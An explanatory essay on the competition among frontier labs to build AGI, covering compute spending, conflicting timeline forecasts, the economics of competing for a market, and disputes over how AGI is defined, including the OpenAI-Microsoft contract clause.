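# Competing to build a technology that does not yet exist

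## What is being competed for, and how this differs from competing for customers

A prospective technology is a capability that people are trying to build but does not yet exist in the form they want. Governments and companies have competed to build such technologies before. The United States built its atomic bomb during the Second World War partly out of fear that Germany would get one first. In the 1960s it competed with the Soviet Union to land a person on the Moon, while British, French, Soviet and American teams worked on supersonic airliners. For years the competitors spent heavily on something that nobody could yet buy or had seen work. The main example today is artificial intelligence (AI) that does intellectual work as well as people, or much better.

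Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. People disagree about the details of both definitions, and about how close today's models are to meeting them.

AGI would also be a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving, like electricity or computing. The bomb and the Moon lander each had a single purpose. AGI's breadth is a large part of its appeal to the people paying for it, and many outside the industry expect that breadth too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity,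 and another 35% to the two levels above it, whose examples are agriculture and the rise of humans.

### Who is competing in late 2026

The companies that develop the most capable AI models of their time are called frontier labs. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the five largest American ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Their main input is "compute", the work of very large numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, with Anthropic well behind and SpaceXAI probably fifth. These estimates are rough. Outsiders can't see how Google divides its machines between DeepMind and its other businesses, so DeepMind might have had the equivalent of 1 million of Nvidia's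 H100 chips, or 2.5 million.

The best-known Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which also trades as Z.ai. They have far fewer resources. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in one recent year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap in results is much smaller than the gap in spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones.

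The labs are fairly open about what they are trying to build. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by the spring of 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief, had said the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta has a superintelligence division, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes superintelligence as "in sight", according to Gizmodo. All of these companies also have ordinary products and customers, so they compete for customers while competing to build these systems, and it helps to consider the two contests separately.

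### A contest with nothing yet to divide

Phone makers compete for a share of the phones people buy each year. If one company improves its camera, it can tell from the next quarter's sales whether buyers cared. A middling phone still earns some money, and the company in third place can stay comfortably in business for decades.

Hardly any of this carries over to AGI. Existing AI has plenty of customers, and Epoch AI finds that demand for the output of models is growing much faster than supply. But nobody is buying AGI yet, so labs have no AGI customers to take from one another. They also have no AGI sales figures from which to learn that their approach is wrong. A lab can win customers with a cheaper, faster chatbot without getting any closer to AGI.

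The reward also comes only if and when the technology is built. A phone business half the size is worth about half as much, but a half-built atomic bomb is useless as a weapon. AI is an important partial exception because the unfinished versions can be sold, so a lab that never reaches AGI may still have a good software business. But the extra value of AGI itself would come only once it is built, and that may never happen, or someone else may do it.

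It is also uncertain when that event will happen. Phone makers argue about whether the market will grow by 3% or 6%, while AI researchers disagree by more than twenty years about when the central product will exist, and some say it may not exist this century.

A single competitor might win most of the prize, meaning what the first to succeed gains beyond what later arrivals gain. In the extreme case, a winner-take-all contest, the runner-up gets nothing. A patent can produce that result by law. With AGI, the usual argument is that a lab whose AI does research faster than people can might pull away from everyone else. The record with existing models gives little support for this, since a four-month lag is short, but it can't settle the matter because the argument is about AGI.

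Finally, the competitors have no agreed specification. The engineers of a supersonic airliner knew that it had to carry paying passengers and exceed the speed of sound, and anyone with instruments could check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people. Its discussion of expert surveys shows how much forecasts depend on such wording. Experts usually estimate when machines will outperform humans at every task. In one survey they also estimated when the "full automation of labor" would happen, which requires that employers actually put the machines to work. Their answer was 2116, compared with 2164 in an earlier round. Two labs could both be trying in good faith to build AGI and be building rather different things.

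### Two forecasts of two different milestones

The doubt about timing deserves a closer look, because two careful forecasts from 2026 seem at first to describe different planets.

On November 10 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human team in the world and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

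Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues used these figures to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had forecast under a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. They then used several simple extrapolations to estimate that the AI researcher would arrive between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

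The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between April 20 and May 11, before that evidence existed. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

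Part of the gap comes from differences between the milestones. An AI that replaces researchers inside one company may be no use to a dentist's receptionist, may be very expensive to run, and may not be for sale. A lab could therefore have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while the panel still said, correctly by its own definition, that AGI did not exist.

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, however. The two groups also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may well reach its harder milestone before 2028, while the panel gave its own milestone roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039, once the 80% is multiplied in. Yet the AI Futures Project's milestone demands more ability, since it measures AI against top experts rather than very good professionals. It leaves out the panel's price limit and commercial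 release requirement, but those would have to cause an enormous delay to account for the difference.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. The panel's own near-term forecasts also lean towards underestimating progress. Its experts expected the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. An Anthropic model was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

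This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, perhaps by a lot. It is a weaker reason to adopt 2027, because 18 months is a short record and the November forecast depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range. Serious people hold both views, and the number of chips a manager should order this winter differs greatly depending on who is right.

### Competing in a market and competing for one

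Economists distinguish competition *in* a market from competition *for* a market. When several bus companies run along the same streets, they compete in the market for each passenger, every day. If the town council instead auctions the right to run all the buses for ten years, the companies compete for the market before service begins, and the winner then has the passengers to itself. A contest for a patent resembles the auction, and so does a contest for AGI, if being first really does shut the others out.

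When firms compete for a market, does the company that already sells the old product try harder or less hard than a newcomer? *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys half a century of answers. Kenneth Arrow gave the classic answer in 1962.

Suppose only one firm makes a certain machine part. Each part costs $60 to make, and at a price of P dollars the firm sells 100 − P of them a day. Its most profitable price is $80, at which it sells 20 parts, makes $20 on each, and earns $400 a day. Now suppose someone could invent a process that cuts the cost to $40 a part. With the new process, the firm would charge $70, sell 30 parts, and earn $900 a day. The invention is worth $500 a day to the firm, because it already earns $400 without it.

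In a competitive industry, by contrast, many firms make the same part for $60 and have competed the price down to $60, so none of them makes a profit. Suppose one of them invents the new process and patents it. It can't charge $70, because the others would undercut it, so it charges just under $60, sells 40 parts and earns about $800 a day. This is less than the monopolist's $900, but all of it is new profit. The competitive firm therefore gains about $800 a day from the invention, while the monopolist gains only $500. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's profit from the invention replaces profit it was already making.

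Arrow's monopolist, however, has no rival for the patent. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when an outsider can compete for it. If the outsider gets the patent, it sells at just under $60 and the old firm sells nothing. The old firm is now comparing $900 a day with zero. Its $400 no longer affects the comparison, because that money disappears whoever wins. The old firm will therefore pay up to $900 a day for the patent, while the outsider will pay at most $800, so the old firm wins the bidding and stays a monopolist. This is preemption, which means acting earlier or spending more than one otherwise would to keep a rival from succeeding.

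The $100 between the two bids is the profit that competition would have destroyed. This difference disappears if the invention is what Arrow called drastic, meaning so good that the old process offers no competition at all. For example, if the new process cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable price is $55, which the old process can't match, and whoever owns the patent earns $2,025 a day.

| Cost with the new process | Can a rival get the patent? | Worth to the incumbent, per day | Worth to an outsider or competitive firm, per day |
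|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | No (Arrow) | $500 | $800 |
| $40 | Yes (Gilbert and Newbery) | $900 | $800 |
| $10 | No (Arrow) | $1,625 | $2,025 |
| $10 | Yes (Gilbert and Newbery) | $2,025 | $2,025 |

Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the tie in the bottom row breaks in the outsider's favour when spending improves the odds of a discovery but doesn't guarantee it. The incumbent keeps collecting its $400 every day until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry.

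AGI would presumably be a drastic innovation in Arrow's sense, since few people would pay for today's models if they could have it. Frontier labs are quick to make their own products obsolete, even though Arrow's argument implies that they should be slow to do so. A later refinement of the argument suggests why. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, studies a leader whose patent is running out. As the expiry date approaches, the leader has less existing profit to lose and invests more in the next invention. A model on sale today is a bit like a patent with a few months left, because rivals will soon match it whatever its owner does. The owner therefore gives up very little by replacing it. Google probably has more reason to hesitate, since a really good AI assistant may cost it some of the revenue from advertising beside search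 results.

In Gilbert and Newbery's argument, a firm fears losing its present business to someone else's invention, and this fits the labs fairly well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. He reads the company as saying that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

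Their conclusion that the incumbent wins fits AI much less well. Gilbert lists four conditions for that result: the highest spender wins with near certainty, the patent keeps everyone else out, there is no other way to enter the market, and the incumbent faces no competition in the old product. None of these holds for AI in 2026. Five large labs sell rival models, spending more only improves a lab's chances, and no patent covers AGI. A lab therefore can't end the contest by outspending its rivals, though it has the same motive to spend as the incumbent.

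### The same chips for both contests

All the frontier labs compete in today's market and for tomorrow's at the same time, and they can use the same chips to serve customers and to run research experiments. Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually clear view of how one lab divides its compute. The company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts the company's research compute at $4.1 billion and its compute for customers at $2.7 billion. The share for customers seems to have shrunk, though the two sets of figures come from different sources and may not count the same things.

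Epoch AI finds that at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the long final training runs that produce finished models are a small part of research spending on compute. The rest pays for things like experiments, including many that fail.

Much of this research would happen even if nobody believed in AGI, because labs also need it to keep their customers. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and a lab that stopped improving its models would soon lose some of them. The contest for customers and the contest for AGI overlap, which is one reason the labs can pursue both. They conflict when there are not enough chips for both.

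In the spring of 2026 there were not enough chips to meet demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how Anthropic capped its customers' use during peak hours, and how OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. This is ordinary competition for customers. Anthropic also scheduled its training runs around the busy hours to save money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too many chips, a mistake he said there was "no hedge on earth" against.

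A lab can use a scarce block of chips to serve customers or to do research. Suppose serving customers would bring in $500 million of profit, while research would raise the lab's chance of being first to AGI by one percentage point. If being first is worth $100 billion on the day it happens, that percentage point is worth $1 billion on that day. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it is worth about $910 million now if the day is a year away, and the chips should go to research. If the day comes in 2050, it is worth about $100 million now, and the chips should go to customers. The numbers are made up, and no real lab knows how much one more block of chips changes its chances. But the sooner a lab expects AGI, the more reason it has to put chips into research. The two forecasts therefore lead to different allocations, and a lab that believes in 2027 will turn away paying customers for reasons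 that look foolish to a lab that believes in 2050.

The two contests also differ in whether it makes sense to sell to rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's suppliers, several of which compete with it. Google and SpaceX rent it chips while running frontier labs of their own, SpaceX's being SpaceXAI. Amazon and Microsoft also supply it, and both sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. This is normal in business, where a phone maker may buy its screens from a competitor. It would be strange in a winner-take-all contest for AGI, since every chip rented to Anthropic improves its chance of finishing first. Perhaps the suppliers doubt that the prize will go to one winner, or that it will come soon. They may also just want the rent and a share in the result, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's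 prospectus warns that suppliers could put their own needs for compute first.

A similar conflict arises once a new model is ready. In the market for today's AI, a lab with the best model should put it on sale quickly, before somebody else has a better one. Customers pay for it and find its faults. But if the model is good enough to help with AI research, the lab also has reasons to keep it inside the company. Doing so saves the chips that customers would have used and denies rival researchers a tool that would speed up their own work. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI already makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, using a model for research is already valuable, and it becomes more valuable as models improve. A lab can both sell a model and use it internally, which is the obvious choice while models are only moderately useful in research. The temptation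 to hold a model back is greatest when it comes closest to replacing the researchers, which is also when outsiders would have the most trouble telling that any lab had built the technology they were competing to build.

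## What counts as finishing

A finish line is the event that the competitors, or the people who pay them, treat as success. For a technology that does not yet exist, someone has to choose that event, often before anyone knows how to bring it about. It may be a physical event such as an explosion or a landing, but it may also be reaching a pass mark on a test, meeting a condition in a contract, or just announcing that the work is done. The choice matters because it can change which competitor is ahead.

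### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

Physical events are the easiest to check. When the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone watching could tell that it had worked. But competitors can still disagree about which event counts. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before the British and French Concorde. Concorde was first to carry passengers, starting in January 1976, almost two years before the Tu-144. It kept carrying them until 2003, while the Tu-144's passenger service lasted seven months.

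The Americans chose the Moon deliberately. On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, in a one-page memo, President John F. Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets by putting a laboratory in space, making a trip around the Moon, landing a rocket there, or sending a man there and back. He also asked whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

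Johnson consulted, among others, Wernher von Braun, who was building NASA's large rockets. Von Braun replied on April 29 that the United States had no good chance of being first with a laboratory in orbit, because the Soviets already had powerful rockets. He thought it had a sporting chance of sending a crew around the Moon first. Its chance of landing a crew first was excellent, because a landing was so much harder that it would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets were flying, and they probably didn't have one either. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out.

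The United States had chosen the finish line where the Soviet lead mattered least, but the Soviets never agreed to it. Their government did not formally commit to a crewed landing until 1964, and for years after the American landing in 1969, Soviet officials maintained that they had not been racing to the Moon. In April 1971 the Soviet Union launched Salyut 1, the first space station, a goal von Braun had expected it to reach before the United States.

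AI companies also favour particular definitions of finishing. Milmo and Kerr (2025), in *‘It’s missing something’*, report that Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, which sells AI internationally, told a Senate hearing that the winner between the United States and China would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. The two governments also have somewhat different goals.

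Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Milmo and Kerr interviewed, compares the pursuit of AGI to an Apollo programme whose engineers don't understand gravity or know how far away the Moon is, but keep building a bigger rocket in the hope that it will be enough.

### Tests, and what happens when models pass them

When no physical event can mark the finish, the organisers of a contest can write a test. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It specified in the rules how error would be measured, and it scored the entries on a set of ratings it kept secret. In 2009 two teams got the same score, and Netflix paid the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier. The result was clear, but Netflix never used the full winning system. Its engineers later said that the extra accuracy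 did not justify the work of installing it.

AI researchers have repeatedly found that a machine can clearly pass a test without the result meaning much. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran such a test, in which judges had five-minute chats with a person and a machine and had to say which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a particular character, 73% of the time, but AI labs carried on as before.

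Mathematics is a more demanding example. The hardest section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better.

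Hardly anyone took this as the arrival of AGI. Sceptics of AI are often accused of moving the goalposts at such moments, and sometimes they do, but there is also a decent reason to change the test. In people, different abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve Tier 4 problems can almost certainly also learn the routines of a new office within a month, so an examiner can test the first ability to find out about the second. AI models can have the first ability without the second. Each time a model passes, the examiners learn that their test measured less than they had hoped, and they write another. Matt Murphy, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told Milmo and Kerr that he expected the definition of AGI to keep changing in this way, with the bar rising each time.

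### Four attempts to define AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison traces the phrase through OpenAI's web pages to April 2018 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). To measure whether a system meets this definition, an economist would first have to decide how to count work.

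Suppose a country has 100 workers. Thirty work at desks and earn $100,000 each, and seventy do physical work and earn $40,000 each. An AI then outperforms all the desk workers and none of the others. Counted by jobs, it outperforms people at 30% of the work, which is less than half, so AGI has not arrived. Counted by wages, the share is 52%, because desk workers earn $3 million of the $5.8 million total, so AGI has arrived. If the AI is cheap, the price of desk work will soon drop so much that its share of the total falls below half, and by next year's prices the same AI will no longer count as AGI.

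*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out several levels of performance instead of a single threshold. It compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with people who know both languages. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI beats everyone. To be graded as a general system, a model must reach the given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at "Emerging". They did not list the tasks, so two testers could grade the same model differently.

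*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory from human intelligence testing to divide these abilities into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory, and reading and writing, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored just under 60%.

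GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, made much the same complaint. According to Milmo and Kerr, he called the model a significant step towards AGI but said that it lacked "many things quite important", such as the ability to go on learning after its release. Under equal weighting, a model with a zero for memory can never score above 90%, even if it is better than any living mathematician. Hendrycks and colleagues want a mind with no large gaps, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do. A well-educated adult would not meet the charter's standard, because they would not outperform other people at most economically valuable work.

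The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a lab could do without its staff. An "Automated Coder" could replace everyone who writes code at an AI company. The next two, Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, are the milestones in the group's November forecast. These milestones are useful for forecasting because they describe what would speed up AI progress. But they depend on whether a company would rather lose its programmers or its AI, a choice it doesn't have to make. All the frontier labs still employ programmers.

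| Definition | Who could check it | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economists, after agreeing how to count work | No, if physical work counts in full; disputed for desk work |
| "Competent" in *Levels of AGI* | Outside testers, after agreeing on a list of tasks | Plausibly |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Outside testers, with the tests the paper describes | GPT-5 did not; later models can't while they lack lasting memory |
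| Automated Coder | The lab itself | Perhaps close, but no lab has shown it |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Leading experts in many fields | No |

Aaron Rosenberg, an investor at Radical Ventures and former head of strategy at DeepMind, suggested to Milmo and Kerr that AGI might mean performance at the 80th percentile or better in 80% of economically relevant digital tasks. He thought this was achievable by about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to judge a stricter version, with both numbers set at 90. Small changes to such numbers can move a forecast by years, which is a much more serious problem in a contract than in a survey.

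### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to license Microsoft some of its "pre-AGI" technology, but not AGI itself. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract included the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. OpenAI said its board would decide when that definition had been met, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*.

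OpenAI would therefore decide when Microsoft's rights ran out. This gave OpenAI an obvious reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to disagree. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, and a hasty declaration would have put both at risk, so the conflict was not an immediate problem.

The companies later seem to have added a profit threshold. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a 2023 agreement that neither company had disclosed. According to the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

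This is an odd measure of intelligence, since a decent chatbot with enough advertising might eventually make $100 billion, while a brilliant system would make nothing if its owner gave it away. It makes more sense as a measure of whether the investors have earned a sufficient return. Court documents lend this reading some support. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning papers from early 2023, by which time the company had invested about $13 billion. The $92 billion target is close enough to $100 billion to suggest that both figures came from the same kind of calculation. On this view, Microsoft was happy for AGI to end the arrangement as long as it had already been paid.

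Even the profit test depended on judgment, because it required only that the systems be *able* to generate the money. Somebody would have had to assess a forecast of future profits, and the two companies would have had opposite interests in the result.

In October 2025 they changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The new terms also reduced what the verdict would decide. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run until 2032, and would include models built after AGI. Three things still depended on AGI:

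- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would remain the exclusive home of OpenAI's interface for software developers until AGI.

The revenue share was reportedly about 20%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, so the panel's verdict would have been worth about $2 billion to OpenAI for every $10 billion in later revenue. Transformer also notes that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or which definition it would use. An impartial panel is an improvement on letting an interested party decide, but the panel still needs to know which rules to apply.

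As far as anyone knows, the panel never had to rule. On February 27, 2026, the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. They then rewrote the deal again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that the revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

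Willison took that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, as did The Verge's AI reporter in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026). They are very probably right, but the announcement mentions neither AGI nor Microsoft's rights to the research methods, so part of the old condition may still apply to those rights until 2030.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Just before the February announcement, The Information reported that Amazon was negotiating to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI either went public or reached an AGI milestone. Reuters repeated the report but could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

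The companies then confirmed the amounts but disclosed only some of the conditions. OpenAI (2026) announced that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American financial regulator, Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, but would have to buy them all if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones". The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028. Amazon attached the agreement but blacked out the passages that would identify the milestones.

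Altman's own remarks count against the AGI theory. On the day he signed the contract, he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," as quoted in GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. This doesn't strictly rule out the theory, since a payment could still start when AGI arrives, but it would have been a strange thing to say if the contract had an AGI trigger.

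Amazon has since paid in full. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites a July 31 filing. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. Amazon may have exercised its right to buy early, or OpenAI may have met an unspecified milestone, so outsiders cannot use the payment as evidence that AGI has or has not arrived.

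By the spring of 2026, the two companies with the most experience of tying money to AGI had replaced the best-documented AGI condition in business with fixed dates and a cap. Revenue payments would run through 2030 and a licence through 2032. The lawyers may have concluded that no court could apply the definition of AGI, or AGI may have begun to seem close enough that neither company wanted so much money to depend on one verdict.

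### Declaring it done

When the goal of a race is vague enough, a competitor can simply announce that they have reached it. The most famous example is the race to read the whole of human DNA. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company, soon named Celera, would do it in three years. The public project brought its dates forward and decided to produce a "working draft" first. Relations between the two sides became very bad.

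Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, invited Venter and Francis Collins, the leader of the public project, to his house, where they agreed to call the race a tie. On June 26, 2000, Venter and Collins stood beside President Bill Clinton at the White House for a joint announcement. John Sulston, who led the British part of the public project, later wrote that the organisers had picked that day because both Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, were free.

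Neither team had a complete genome. The public draft covered roughly 90% of the gene-rich regions and had more than 100,000 gaps. The public project declared completion again in April 2003, with a few hundred gaps and about 8% of the genome still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not put in order. A gap-free sequence appeared in 2022, but it came from cells with no Y chromosome. A complete Y chromosome sequence followed in 2023.

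The 2000 announcement was still useful. It let two exhausted rivals stop fighting over who was first, and because the data could be checked, everyone could see what remained to be done. A declaration of AGI would not come with a similar list of remaining work.

Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm, declared "AGI is here, now" in an early 2026 essay titled *2026: This is AGI*. The essay defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", and admits that investors have no authority to propose a technical definition. In its main example, a company founder asks an AI agent to find someone for a job dealing with software developers. The agent looks through job titles, finds them uninformative, switches to conference talks, and checks which speakers have a real following online. After 31 minutes, it recommends one person and drafts her an email.

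That is a real change from a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it is a low standard compared with the definitions above. By the essay's own estimate, agents could then work reliably for about 30 minutes, and they sometimes confidently took the wrong approach. The essay was for founders deciding what to build, and for them "good enough to hire" may well be the threshold that matters. But a firm that invests in startups has a strong incentive to tell founders that the technology is already here. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, made a similar point about the labs in 2025, telling Milmo and Kerr that claims of superintelligence reflected competitive positioning more than technical breakthroughs.

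The US government went further in September 2026 and renamed the whole field. President Donald Trump thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He let his social media followers choose between "superior intelligence" and "super intelligence", and the second won with 65% of over 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. On September 29 Trump signed an executive order "to replace the term" artificial intelligence, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) quotes the order's reasoning that improving capabilities represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

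The order renamed AI without changing its legal definition. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that "Super Intelligence" now covers whatever federal law already defines as AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That would include the film-rating software that Netflix wanted to improve in 2006. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

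Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a technical meaning. Researchers use it for AI far more capable than the best people, which several labs say they are trying to build. If Congress adopts the broader sense, a law meant to govern superintelligence in the older sense will need another word or a very careful definitions section.

### Whether there is a line at all

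Some people have concluded from these problems of definition that AGI has no finish line. Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that the idea of AGI wrongly assumes intelligence is a single capability that a machine could reproduce as a whole. AI produces some of the results of human thought without thinking as people do, just as aeroplanes fly by different means from birds. Krikke therefore expects AI to spread as electricity did, through decades of installation and adaptation. Nobody owns electricity, and the countries that gained most from it were the ones that put it to use. A government that races to build AGI may end up with the best models in the world but an economy that barely uses them.

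The part about electricity is persuasive for today's models. Several companies have similar models, whose value depends largely on how customers use them. Economists can also model a contest with no final step, in which firms keep trying to stay ahead. The part about birds and aeroplanes gives the conclusion less support. Aeroplanes don't flap, but there was still a first powered flight, and people could recognise it. Krikke's claim that current systems reason shallowly in unfamiliar situations has also become less convincing, at least in mathematics.

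One reply does not depend on comparing machines with people. Unlike electricity, AI that could do AI research by itself would help build its next generation. Crossing that threshold would be a distinct event even if nobody ever agreed on what "general" or "intelligence" means.

When each generation of AI builds the next, progress accelerates only while each generation takes less time to build than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before it. The next takes 9.6 months, the one after that 7.7, and so on. However many generations follow, the total never quite reaches 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Now suppose instead that the easy discoveries are made first, so each generation takes 10% longer than the last. The generations take 12 months, then 13.2, then 14.5, and the research slows down even though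 it still runs without people.

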